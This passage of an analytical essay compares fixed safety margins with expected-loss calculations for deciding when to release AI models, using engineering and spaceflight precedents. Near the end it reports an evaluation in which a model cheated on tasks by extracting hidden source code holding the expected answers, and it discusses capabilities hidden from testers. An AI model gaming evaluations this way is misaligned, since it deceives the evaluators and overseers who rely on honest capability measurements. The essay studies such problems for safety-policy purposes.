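Suppose the developer releases a model only if q is below 1 percent. Then T − m must be greater than the 0.99 quantile of headroom, which is the value that 99 percent of such models stay below. In general, the developer releases the model when m + M is below T, where the safety margin M is the (1 − K/L) quantile of headroom. A developer who adds M to each score and compares the sum with T will therefore make the same decisions as one who calculates expected loss, provided they agree on K, L and the distribution of headroom.

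Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that a quantile is the best single forecast when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. If a developer had to publish one estimate of a model's true capability, and the loss per point were 100 times as large for an underestimate as for an overestimate, the best estimate would be the same quantile, about m + M.

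### The exponential case

The size of the margin depends on how headroom is distributed. The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, under which most models hide a little and a few hide a lot. The chance that headroom exceeds x points is exp(−x/g), where g is the average. Setting this equal to K/L gives

M = g ln(L/K)

With an average headroom g of 5 points and a loss ratio of 100, the margin M is 5 × ln 100, or about 23 points. Raising the loss ratio to 1,000 increases the margin to about 34.5 points. Doubling the loss ratio adds about 3.5 points, whereas doubling g doubles the margin.

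Van Dantzig's formula for dikes has the same logarithmic form. In TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, the first Delta Committee's figures for South Holland give an optimal yearly flood probability of 1 in 125,000 and dike height of 5.83 meters.

### Reading a margin backward

Anyone who knows a developer's margin can turn the formula around:

L/K = exp(M/g)

If g is 5, a developer who adds 10 points is acting as though a miss is only e², or about 7.4, times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to defend for a capability that could kill thousands of people. The developer might reply that its testers are better and g is only 2, in which case the same margin implies a ratio of about 148. This reply is useful because it replaces an argument about whether 10 points "feels" safe with a claim about elicitation that someone can check.

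For the South Holland dikes, politicians settled on 1 in 10,000 a year after the calculation gave 1 in 125,000. By the formula, their choice would be best only if a flood did about 2 billion guilders of damage, but the committee's figure was 24.2 billion. The dike they chose is about 80 centimeters lower than the one the calculation called for. People at the time expected the actual chance of a flood to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, so they were relying on a reserve that the number did not include. According to TU Delft, later analysis found no such reserve for most dikes, because the ground in or under a dike can also give way. River dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often had a yearly failure probability of around 1 in 100.

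*Cost and safety optimization of structural design specifications* infers the cost of failure implied by existing designs and uses it to calculate consistent load factors for bridges. But the implied cost depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. In *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, Ditlevsen found that two about equally justifiable probabilistic formats could imply failure costs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

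The loss ratio implied by an AI margin depends on the assumed distribution of headroom. A 23-point margin implies a loss ratio of 100 if headroom is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 points. If headroom is instead normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the implied ratio is more than 6,000. A developer or regulator who quotes an implied loss ratio should therefore state the distribution they assumed.

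### Factors as margins

A multiplicative buffer, such as Anthropic's former sixfold one, is also an added margin on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying effective compute by six adds about 2.6 doublings, so the formula still works if g is the average headroom in doublings. If testers miss half a doubling on average, a margin of 2.6 doublings implies a loss ratio of about 176.

Anthropic tested only at every fourfold increase, though, which left a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings, for hidden headroom. If testers missed half a doubling on average, the implied loss ratio at that point was only about 3. A ratio of 100 would require a factor of 4.9 for headroom and a total buffer of about 20 (4 × 4.9). Nobody has measured headroom in doublings, so these figures show only how much of a buffer the testing schedule can use up.

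### When the average is uncertain

So far the developer has known g. Suppose instead that g is equally likely to be 5 or 10 points. Using the average, 7.5, gives a margin of 34.5 points, which is too small. At that margin, the model has a 1.6 percent chance of being over the threshold, above the 1 percent limit for a loss ratio of 100. The chance is 0.1 percent if g is 5 and 3.2 percent if g is 10.

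The correct margin comes from averaging the probabilities instead of the values of g:

½ exp(−M/5) + ½ exp(−M/10) = 0.01

The solution is a margin of about 39 points. At that distance, 98 percent of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that g is 10, so that case mostly determines the margin. Even if the chance that g is 10 were only one in ten, the margin would be 27.6 points, compared with 25.3 from the average.

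Structural engineers also put both kinds of uncertainty, the natural variation in a load and their own ignorance about it, into a single probability. Vrouwenvelder explains that they treat both as degrees of belief so that they can combine them and update them when new information arrives. For an AI developer, the new information could be a study of how much past tests missed. If the study showed that g was 5, the margin would fall from 39 to 23, and the developer could release models in a 16-point band that it would otherwise have treated as dangerous.

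### A model measured at 43.5

Suppose the threshold is 70 and a model scores 43.5. Average headroom is 5 points and the loss ratio is 100, so the margin is 23 points. The score plus the margin is 66.5, which is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model.

The chance that the model is over the threshold anyway is exp(−26.5/5), or 0.5 percent. With L at 100,000 expert-days, releasing it has an expected loss of 500. Safeguards would cost 1,000, so release is the better of those two options. But the developer could also keep testing. In the worked example of optimal effort, which has the same chance and loss, 115 more days of testing cut the total expected cost to about 165, or 170 counting the safeguards that the developer would sometimes have to add.

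Here the margin is used to decide whether to release the model on the present evidence, and the effort model to decide whether to get more evidence first. The table applies both to four scores, in expert-days, assuming testers have a 2 percent chance per day of finding a capability the model has.

| Score | Chance model is over 70 | Release now | Safeguards now | Test first | Decision with 23-point margin | Cheapest choice |
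|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03% | 34 | 1,000 | No gain | Release | Release |
| 43.5 | 0.5% | 500 | 1,000 | 170 | Release | Test for 115 days |
| 50 | 1.8% | 1,830 | 1,000 | 250 | Safeguards | Test for 180 days |
| 68 | 67% | 67,000 | 1,000 | 1,080 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

At a score of 50, the margin errs in the other direction. It leads the developer to spend 1,000 expert-days on safeguards, although the model has a 98 percent chance of being safe and 180 days of testing would usually clear it. More testing is worthwhile for every score between about 32 and 67, so the margin alone is enough only outside that range.

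Testing is most valuable for a model right at the margin's cut-off, a score of 47 here. By the measure in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, perfect information about such a model would be worth about 990 expert-days. The first day of real testing is worth about λK, or 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expert-days. If the testers were more than 20 times less effective, that first day would be worth less than the day it takes, and the margin would give the right answer for every score. Even if they were only ten times less effective, the choice with the lowest expected loss would match the margin's decision in every row of the table.

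The table assumes that λ is the same at every distance. But testers probably need longer to bring out 27 hidden points than 3, so the table overstates the value of testing low-scoring models.

The two methods can also be combined into one rule. Each day of testing without a find lowers the chance of danger by the same proportion as λg extra points of distance from the threshold, which here is 0.1 point. More testing stops being worthwhile when the chance falls to 0.05 percent, which corresponds to a distance of 38 points. The developer should release the model once its distance, plus 0.1 point for each day of testing without a find, reaches 38 points. The model at 43.5 is 26.5 points from the threshold, so it needs 11.5 more points, or 115 days of testing without a find.

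Statisticians have known since the 1940s that the best way to stop an experiment can be a set of fixed thresholds. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes the case where each observation and each kind of error has a cost. The experimenter continues until the evidence for either conclusion reaches its threshold. In the A/B tests that the overview covers, fixed thresholds are exactly optimal only under simple assumptions with equal error costs. Numerical results suggest that little is lost when the costs are moderately unequal, but a loss ratio of 100 is much more unequal than that.

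Developers of AI agents have begun to separate the two questions in the same way. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a check for agents that rely on stored information. The agent may act if the expected loss and the probability of harm are within set limits, and a separate calculation determines whether more checking is worthwhile. The paper uses the full optimization as a benchmark, while the agent follows a simpler rule.

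### Calibrating a margin for a class of models

A regulator or company could do the expected-loss calculation once for a class of models and publish the result as a simple rule. For example, the rule for cybersecurity tests might require a distance of 38 points from the threshold and credit one point for every ten clean expert-days. Evaluators would apply it without estimating any probabilities. People who disagreed could examine the calculation behind it, and a developer could not adjust the loss estimates for a model it was eager to release.

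Structural codes work this way when engineers calibrate partial factors to a target. In *Target Reliability II*, Köhler (2025) compares writing such a code to a game against chance, because the writer has to choose the number before knowing which structures people will build. Someone writing a rule for AI would likewise have to choose it before knowing which models people will train.

A single margin loses some accuracy when models in a class differ in average headroom. Suppose half the models have an average headroom of 5 points and half have 10, and evaluators can't tell which is which. The best single margin under the simple release rule is again 39 points. That is 16 more than the first group needs and 7 fewer than the second needs, so models in the second group have a 2 percent chance of being over the threshold. If evaluators could tell the groups apart, for instance because one consists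 of models that use tools, separate margins would be better.

The class could also depend on how a developer releases the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a number for the type of access. The number is 1 for a public service, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download. If downloadable weights made L ten times as large, the required distance in the example would rise by 11.5 points, from 38 to 49.5.

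Their paper is also the closest existing attempt to derive common AI thresholds from expected harm. It estimates the added harm from attempts, success rates and damage, as in the earlier example of ten groups attempting an attack. The result is meant to help set the threshold, not to decide releases. The inputs for cyberattacks are the researchers' own illustrative estimates. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes instead that required safety buffers depend on a model's effective compute multiplied by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Those scores are proxies for the harm the model could do, so the buffers are easier to calculate but harder to connect to an actual loss.

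A calibrated margin also needs an accepted level of risk, which companies have barely stated. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI at 20 percent for defining its risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its definition of severe harm to its capability thresholds.

Some dangers are too large for a standard margin. The JCSS's *Target Reliability*, from a joint committee of structural safety experts, lists nine targets for the yearly probability of failure, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer. But if the cost of building plus the cost of failure is more than ten times the cost of building alone, and the losses are also large in absolute terms, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure shouldn't be built. A capability that could help someone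 start a pandemic would belong in that category. A standard margin suits dangers that are serious but recur often enough to be grouped into a class.

For dangers to life, the rule could also include a limit that does not depend on costs. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* finds the cheapest level of safety without putting a price on deaths, then adds a separate limit on the risk of death. An AI regulator could refuse any release with more than a 0.1 percent chance that the model is over the threshold. If headroom is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 points, this limit alone would require a distance of 34.5 points from the threshold, or equivalent evidence from clean testing, however large the loss from a false alarm.

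A calibrated rule also goes out of date. Den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025), in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, point out that Dutch law keeps each flood standard fixed although the best level of protection changes as the economy grows. They adapted van Dantzig's formula to include growth and rising water, and for 73 stretches of dike its results agreed well with those of the much more complex calculations behind the current standards. Engineers can therefore update a standard with a short formula instead of repeating the full analysis.

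An AI margin would need updating much sooner. If the loss from a miss doubled in a year, the required distance in the example would grow by 3.5 points. If better scaffolds raised average headroom from 5 points to 6, the required distance would grow by 7.6 points, from 38 to 45.6. The rule should therefore specify when its margin expires, so that a developer cannot keep using an old number because nobody has recalculated it.

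## How each method copes with wrong or missing numbers

The calculations so far treated the loss from a miss, the average headroom and the testers' success rate as known. But a developer will get some of these numbers badly wrong and will have no basis for estimating others. These problems can make both a fixed margin and an expected-loss calculation fail, or affect one less than the other.

### Dangers without a probability

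In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that engineers should use both safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment, for different purposes. Probabilistic risk assessment works out the probability of a failure from the events that could cause it. It is particularly useful for setting priorities and estimating how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. They therefore consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

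In AI testing, an error that changes the estimated losses from two dangers by the same factor does not change the best way to divide testing between them. Suppose a developer can divide 200 expert-days between tests for biological and cyber capabilities, and testers find each kind at a rate of 2 percent a day. Without testing, the expected loss is 500 for biology and 100 for cyber. The best split is 140 days for biology and 60 for cyber. If both expected losses are really five times as large, the best split is still 140 and 60, but the total number of days worth spending rises from 150 to 311.

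Hansson's example of a danger without a meaningful probability is that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Nobody could have reliably quantified that reaction before the brakes were in use. How people will use a new AI model is at least as hard to predict.

One reply is that nobody can choose the size of a margin without assuming some distribution. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the safety factor as the ratio of strength to load, both of which vary, so the factor has a distribution too. It argues that a single value of the factor matters in engineering only as a marker of where that distribution lies, and that the probability of failure should replace it. Likewise, an AI developer who adds a margin of 23 points rather than 10 or 60 seems to believe that hidden headroom above 23 points is rare enough to accept.

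Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, argue that the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front also combines facts about brakes and reaction times with a judgment about how much a quick journey is worth. They regard such rules as methods for reaching a decision, not as standards for whether the decision was right. A driver can follow the three-second rule without calculating anything, and someone else can still calculate whether three seconds is enough.

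A fixed safety margin can also be too lenient, as their invented toxicology example shows. A study finds that 4 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram does not blind rats, and the highest harmless dose for rats is plausibly between 2 and 7.3. Other data suggest that people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. The highest harmless dose for people could therefore be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing 4 by the usual factor of ten gives a limit of 0.4, so the rule permits doses that may be harmful.

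Real accidents give some support to both sides. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared calculated risks with later experience in spaceflight and nuclear power. The first full risk study of American reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had suffered three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate four times as high. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had causes that the study left out. Without those two, the rate was close to the prediction, so the study was roughly right about the dangers it included.

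Estimates for the Space Shuttle were further off. In 1982 a consulting firm put the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A model that includes the lessons of both fatal accidents puts the chance on the first flight at about 1 in 12. (Another consultant had arrived at about 1 in 35 in 1983, so a better estimate was possible at the time.)

But Benjamin and colleagues also show that the risk from surprises can be estimated from past systems. Just before the 25th Shuttle flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed calculation would have given. The ratio was about ten for the early Soyuz rockets and about one for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. From such cases they derive a margin to add to a calculated probability. They suggest adding about four times the calculated risk when developers rush a new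 system that relies on new technology and treat cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, and up to nine times under extreme time pressure.

In the worked example of optimal effort, 115 days of testing leave a 0.05 percent chance of an undetected capability. Adding four times that figure gives 0.25 percent, and adding nine times gives 0.5 percent, the same as before any testing. The multipliers come mostly from rockets, and some depend on how Benjamin and colleagues chose to define an early failure rate, so they are only a rough guide for AI. Even so, they suggest a use for margins that is missing from the reply, which is to correct an incomplete calculation.

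### Errors in the testing budget

The effort model's recommendation of 115 days assumes that a miss costs 100,000 expert-days and that testers find a capability at a rate of 2 percent a day. The table shows what happens if the developer follows that plan and one of those assumptions is wrong. Costs are in expert-days.

| True situation | Cost of the 115-day plan | Lowest possible cost | Chance of an undetected capability |
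|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 165 | 165 | 0.05% |
| L is half as large | 140 | 130 | 0.05% |
| L is twice as large | 215 | 200 | 0.05% |
| λ is half as large | 273 | 261 | 0.16% |
| L is a tenth as large | 120 | 50 | 0.05% |
| L is ten times as large | 615 | 280 | 0.05% |
| λ is a tenth as large | 512 | 500 | 0.40% |

If the true L is half or twice the assumed value, or the true λ is half the assumed value, the plan costs less than 10 percent more than the best possible one. If the true λ is twice the assumed value, the plan costs 120 and the best possible plan costs 100, because the last 40 days of testing are not worth their cost. The total cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a plan that is 35 days too short is only slightly worse than the right one. A tenfold error in L more than doubles the cost.

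If the true value of pL is r times the assumed value, the extra cost is

(c/λ)(r − 1 − ln r)

If the estimate is too low, r is above one and the number of wasted expert-days grows almost in proportion to r, but if it is too high, the number grows only logarithmically. An estimate ten times too low wastes 335 expert-days, while one ten times too high wastes 70. The same formula applies to errors in p, such as the consulting firm's estimate for the Shuttle, which was too low by a factor of at least 80.

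A developer can use this asymmetry. Suppose L is probably 100,000 but has a one-in-ten chance of being a million. The calculation uses only the average, 190,000, which calls for 147 days of testing. If L is 100,000, the total of testing and expected loss is 8 expert-days above the ideal. If L is a million, the total is 410 expert-days, instead of the 615 that would result from planning for 100,000.

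The rows for λ are the most worrying in the table. If testers are ten times less effective than the developer thinks, testing hardly works at all, so no plan does much better than the 115-day one. But the developer believes that the remaining chance of danger is 0.05 percent when it is 0.40 percent. The test results wouldn't reveal the error, because a weak test and a harmless model both produce clean days.

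### Errors in the margin

A margin of 23 points is right for a loss ratio of 100 if headroom is exponentially distributed with an average g of 5 points. If the average is really 10, a model at the edge of the margin has a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold, instead of the 1 percent the developer intended. If L is 100,000, releasing that model has an expected loss of 10,000, ten times the cost of safeguards.

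A developer who calculated the expected loss of each release with the same wrong g would also put the chance of danger at 1 percent for the same model and release it at the same score. A wrong g affects both methods equally because the margin is the expected-loss calculation done in advance.

The calculation can benefit from a separate estimate of g for each model, but only if that estimate is more accurate than the average over many models. Suppose g, the average headroom, varies between models with a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 2. A developer estimates a new model's g at 3 from a short study, but such studies have a typical error of 4 points. If the developer relies on the study, the margin will be 14 points. If the model's g is actually 7, the chance of danger at the edge of that margin is 14 percent. Using the overall average instead would have given a margin of 32 points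 and a 1 percent chance.

The best estimate weights the two sources by their precision. Here the short, model-specific study gets a weight of 2² / (2² + 4²), or 0.2. The estimate of g is therefore 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2, and the margin is 29 points, before any allowance for remaining doubt about g. If the study's typical error were 1 point, its weight would rise to 0.8 and the margin would fall to about 17 or 18.

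Sometimes the developer has only a range for g and no idea how to weight the values within it. Clausen and Cantwell describe a decision theory by Isaac Levi for this situation. The decision maker keeps every option that would be best under at least one plausible set of numbers, then picks the one with the least bad worst-case expected result. Suppose that the model from the previous section, which scored 43.5 against a threshold of 70, can't be tested further, and that g is either 5 or 10. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 500 if g is 5 and about 7,100 if g is 10. Adding safeguards has an expected loss of 1,000 either way, so under Levi's rule the developer would add them. With an ordinary expected-loss calculation that gave g = 10 a weight of 5 percent, the expected loss from release would be about 830, and the developer would release the model.

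Levi's rule needs fewer numbers, but it depends heavily on the ends of the range. A developer who admits that g might be 20 can release a model only if it is at least 92 points from the threshold, which would rule out nearly every model on a 100-point test. Evaluators who lack a combined estimate also end up with excessive margins when they add up a worst case for each source of doubt. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, considers a column that supports six floors of a building, each of which carries its maximum load 1 percent of the time. If the floors vary independently, the chance that all six maximums coincide at any time in fifty years is about one in a million, so a column strong enough to carry all six at once is wasteful.

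Hidden headroom also has several sources, such as prompting, tools and later methods. Suppose each of three sources adds 3 points on average and stays below 10 in 99 percent of models. Adding the three 10-point limits gives a margin of 30 points. If the gains are independent and normally distributed, a margin of 21 points would cover 99 percent of models. If a model that responds unusually well to tools also responds unusually well to fine-tuning, the right margin is closer to 30. To choose between 21 and 30, a developer has to know how the sources are related, and nobody has measured that either.

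### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the best estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the best estimate favors options that random errors made look better than they are.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. The figures they first printed for this were too small, and they corrected the table in 2007. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed.

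Suppose an AI developer tests three versions of a model that are equally capable in a dangerous field, and each test score has a random error of 4 points. If the developer releases the version with the lowest score, that version will on average look 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points further from the threshold than it is. With an average headroom of 5 points, the real chance that it is over the threshold is about twice the calculated chance. A margin rule is affected just as much because it uses the same score.

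An expected-loss analysis is more exposed to the curse because it also selects among testing plans by their estimated costs. The more plans an analyst compares, the more luck contributes to the winning plan's estimate. With ten equally good plans, the estimate for the best-looking one is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too optimistic. A company that sets its margin before testing and doesn't change it makes no such selection.

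Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with what the decision maker expected beforehand, using the same kind of weighting that turned an estimated g of 3 into 6.2. A similar paper published a year later used the same approach, as one of its co-authors notes in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). The remedy fails if the prior expectation is wrong, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. That is a real possibility in AI, where the expectation comes from older models, which may be a poor guide to one trained by a new method.

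A fixed margin gives no weight to the headroom estimated for a particular model, while a face-value calculation gives that estimate full weight. The right weight is usually somewhere between, and closer to zero when data are scarce.

### Costs that depend on the format

A developer with no figure for L may not get a reliable one from margins that people already accept. Ditlevsen inferred a wide range of failure costs from equally justifiable structural formats. He also found that structures that are equally reliable under one format are not equally reliable under the other.

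For AI margins, the table adds a third distribution of headroom, the Lomax, to the earlier comparison of the normal and exponential curves. The margin is again 23 points and the average headroom is 5. The Lomax has a fatter tail than the exponential, so very large surprises are more common under it.

| Assumed distribution | Chance that headroom exceeds 23 points | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
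| Normal (standard deviation 5) | 0.016% | 6,400 |
| Exponential | 1% | 100 |
| Lomax (shape 3) | 2.8% | 36 |

An analyst who inferred a ratio of 6,400 from the normal curve and then used it in the exponential formula would recommend a margin of 44 points. With a ratio of 36, inferred from the Lomax curve, the same formula would give 18 points.

Ditlevsen concluded that a code based on decision theory has to prescribe formal values for the cost of failure along with the format in which engineers use them. These values are settings that make the code work consistently, not estimates of real damage. A regulator that wanted AI companies to calculate expected losses would similarly have to fix the distribution and the loss ratio together. Otherwise two companies could use the same official loss ratio with different distributions and end up with very different margins.

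### When the measurement moves

Both methods start from a measured capability m, and in 2026 that number became unreliable for some of the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

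The time-horizon estimate depends on how the evaluators score attempts in which the model cheated. METR's standard method counts them as failures and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is wide because little evidence remains on the longest tasks. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

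Suppose a company had set a capability threshold at 167 hours, about a month of work, with a sixfold margin. At the estimate of 11.3 hours, the model passes, because six times 11.3 is 68. At 71 hours it fails, because six times 71 is 426. At 270 hours it exceeds the threshold even without a margin. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as cheating before the margin can be applied. Covering the whole spread of estimates would take a 24-fold margin, which at the middle estimate would treat the model as capable of 1,700 hours of work.

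The expected-loss calculation has the same trouble with m, but it can take the disagreement between scorings as an input. If average headroom is half a doubling of the time horizon, the chance that the model is over 167 hours is 0.04 percent on the first scoring, 100 percent on the second and about 8 percent on the third. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer should treat the model as dangerous if the scoring that counts cheating as success has even a 1 percent chance of being the right one. That recommendation may be too cautious. The right decision depends on whether tricks that beat a test reveal an ability that would also work outside the test, as they may for a model that might break out of a restricted system.

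METR took a simpler approach, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In effect, METR gave a poor measurement little weight and fell back on its prior expectation, as Smith and Winkler recommend. This approach would have failed if GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the trend.

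Less dramatic changes also affect the estimates. In January, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks, and its estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. In March, METR (2026) reported that the choice of tasks often shifts a result by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. A sixfold margin can absorb any one of these changes. If Anthropic had stated its buffer between tests in hours, the factor of 1.5 that remained would not have covered the change for GPT-5, and the company could not measure that factor confidently anyway.

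A test can't measure a model's ability precisely when the model solves nearly every task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model came close to the maximum score, so the estimate of its time horizon is only a range, from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Adding a margin to a score near the top of a test gives little information about how far the model's ability exceeds the test. Repeating the test won't narrow the range either, so the evaluators need harder tasks.

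### Capabilities nobody foresaw

A fixed margin does better than a calculation when something unforeseen raises a score that testers already track. Suppose a model scores 60 against a threshold of 70. Under the previous section's rule that gives credit for clean testing, the developer would test for 280 days, find nothing and release the model. Then somebody invents a scaffold that adds 12 points, raising the score to 72. The testing gave evidence only about methods the testers knew. A developer with a fixed 23-point margin would have applied safeguards from the start, because 60 plus 23 is over 70, without having to guess where extra points might come from.

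The drawback of this protection is that, on the assumed distribution, 86 percent of models that score 60 are below the threshold, and safeguards take 1,000 expert-days for each of them, compared with an average of about 465 for testing first. The developer who calculates could also include a 2 percent chance of a scaffold like this one, and would then choose safeguards too, since 2 percent is above the 1 percent cut-off. But someone would have to think of the scaffold, or at least reserve some probability for inventions in general, which is close to adopting a margin.

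Both Shuttle accidents were the kind of surprise a safety margin can cover. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated how likely these failures were, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks underappreciated rather than unknown.

Neither method helps with a capability that the tests cannot reveal. If testers type only ordinary English, they will never discover that a model answers dangerous questions in Morse code, so their true rate of discovery, λ, is zero for that ability. The calculation still counts each clean day as evidence of safety, and the margin still adds 23 points to a score that does not measure the danger. Raising the margin to 40 points would help only if the hidden ability tends to grow with the tested one.

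Engineers handle this problem with designs that work whatever the cause of the failure. Hansson's examples include the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver lets go, and the Swedish plan to bury nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. If the copper fails for a reason nobody thought of, the clay may still hold. An AI developer can do something similar by monitoring how people use a model and keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw it. The developer can no longer do this after publishing the model's weights, so an untestable capability is most dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

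## What outsiders can check and what developers can manipulate

So far we have assumed that the developer is uncertain but honest. But a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and a regulator has to judge the company's numbers from outside. Whether the regulator can do this depends on how much the company discloses and how easily it could have manipulated the numbers.

### What an auditor needs

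Anyone can check whether a developer has followed a margin rule. If the threshold is 70, the published margin is 23 and the model scores 55, the score plus the margin is 78, so the model needs safeguards. But readers can't tell from the rule whether a margin of 23 is enough. Anthropic published its sixfold margin in 2023, and outsiders learned only a year later that one set of the company's tests had not been designed to provide it.

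An expected-loss calculation includes the assumptions behind a margin, so a reader who sees a loss ratio of 100 and an average headroom of 5 points can dispute either figure. Readers can do this only if the developer publishes every input, and even then few could check the result. In the earlier comparison, a 23-point margin implied a loss ratio of 36, 100 or 6,400, depending on the assumed shape of the headroom distribution. Most legislators and journalists would not notice if a company switched from one shape to another.

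| What the auditor needs | To check a margin | To check a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold T, the date the developer set it, and every later change | Yes | Yes |
| Score m and the version of the model behind it | Yes | Yes |
| Record of elicitation: methods, tools, attempts, expert-days | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model, to repeat some tests | Yes | Yes |
| Gains from better elicitation on earlier models | To judge whether M is large enough | To check g and the distribution |
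| Testers' success rate on models known to have the ability | To judge the quality of the effort | To check λ |
| Costs L and K, broken into parts | Only to judge the size of M | Yes |
| Probability p before testing, and cost c of a day's testing | No | Yes |

An auditor checking whether a margin is large enough needs almost as much information as one checking an expected-loss calculation, because the right size depends on average headroom and the loss ratio. A fixed margin's simplicity mainly helps outsiders check whether the developer followed its own rule.

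Companies can't publish everything in the table. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons capabilities could help someone build one, and published test questions end up in the training data of later models. The public therefore has to rely on someone who can see the unpublished part. For example, METR could calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic showed METR the private version of its report.

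### Bending the numbers

Suppose thorough elicitation gives a model a score of 55 against a threshold of 70. The developer's margin is 23 points, based on a loss ratio of 100 and an average headroom of 5. The score is within 23 points of the threshold, so the model needs safeguards, but the developer has several ways to change that result without making the model safer.

| What the developer does | Score | Margin | Sum | Threshold | Decision |
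|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests thoroughly and reports honestly | 55 | 23 | 78 | 70 | Safeguards |
| Tests less | 45 | 23 | 68 | 70 | Release |
| Reports a loss ratio of 10 | 55 | 11.5 | 66.5 | 70 | Release |
| Reports an average headroom of 3 | 55 | 13.8 | 68.8 | 70 | Release |
| Reports a loss ratio of 40 and an average headroom of 4 | 55 | 14.8 | 69.8 | 70 | Release |
| Raises the threshold | 55 | 23 | 78 | 80 | Release |

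The model is the same in every row, and it has about a 5 percent chance of being over the original threshold. If L is 100,000 expert-days, releasing it has an expected loss of 5,000 expert-days, compared with 1,000 for safeguards.

A fixed margin gives a developer who wants to release a model a reason to test it badly. Testing less is the easiest way around the margin because it requires no false statement. The developer can skip the fine-tuning, use whatever scaffold it already has, and truthfully report a score of 45. A ten-point gap from weaker testing is not unusual. In the earlier comparison of five coding scaffolds, the worst scored 15 points below the best.

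Weak elicitation also distorts an expected-loss calculation. If the developer keeps its estimate of average headroom at 5 points after lighter testing, it will put the chance of danger at 0.7 percent and release the model. But lighter testing leaves more headroom, so an auditor can ask why the estimate did not rise. The right margin for the lighter test is 33 points, which is the original 23 plus the 10 that the testers left undiscovered.

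A developer that optimizes expected loss can also test thoroughly and then adjust the other inputs, the loss ratio and the average headroom. To release this model by changing only one, it would need a loss ratio below 20 or an average headroom below about 3.3. If it adjusts both, each can change by less. With an average headroom of 4, any loss ratio below 42 is enough, and neither figure would look outrageous to a reviewer.

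Outsiders can use records of earlier models to detect a false headroom figure if the records cover enough models. If the true average is 5 points, the average across 25 models would typically be off by about 1 point, so a claim of 3 would stand out. With four models, the typical error would be 2.5 points, and a claim of 3 would look normal.

Outsiders have no record against which to check a company's loss ratio, which is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. A company can honestly arrive at a ratio lower than society's, because it bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delay and lost sales, while the victims of a disaster bear most of the loss from a miss. For example, if society's ratio is 100, a company that bears the whole loss from a false alarm but expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage from a miss has a ratio of 10.

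The testers' success rate λ is just as easy to overstate. For the earlier model with a 0.5 percent chance of a dangerous ability, claiming a success rate of 4 percent a day instead of 2 percent cuts the recommended testing from 115 expert-days to 75. The developer would then report a remaining chance of 0.025 percent when the true chance is 0.11 percent.

### Forecasts by people who want the project

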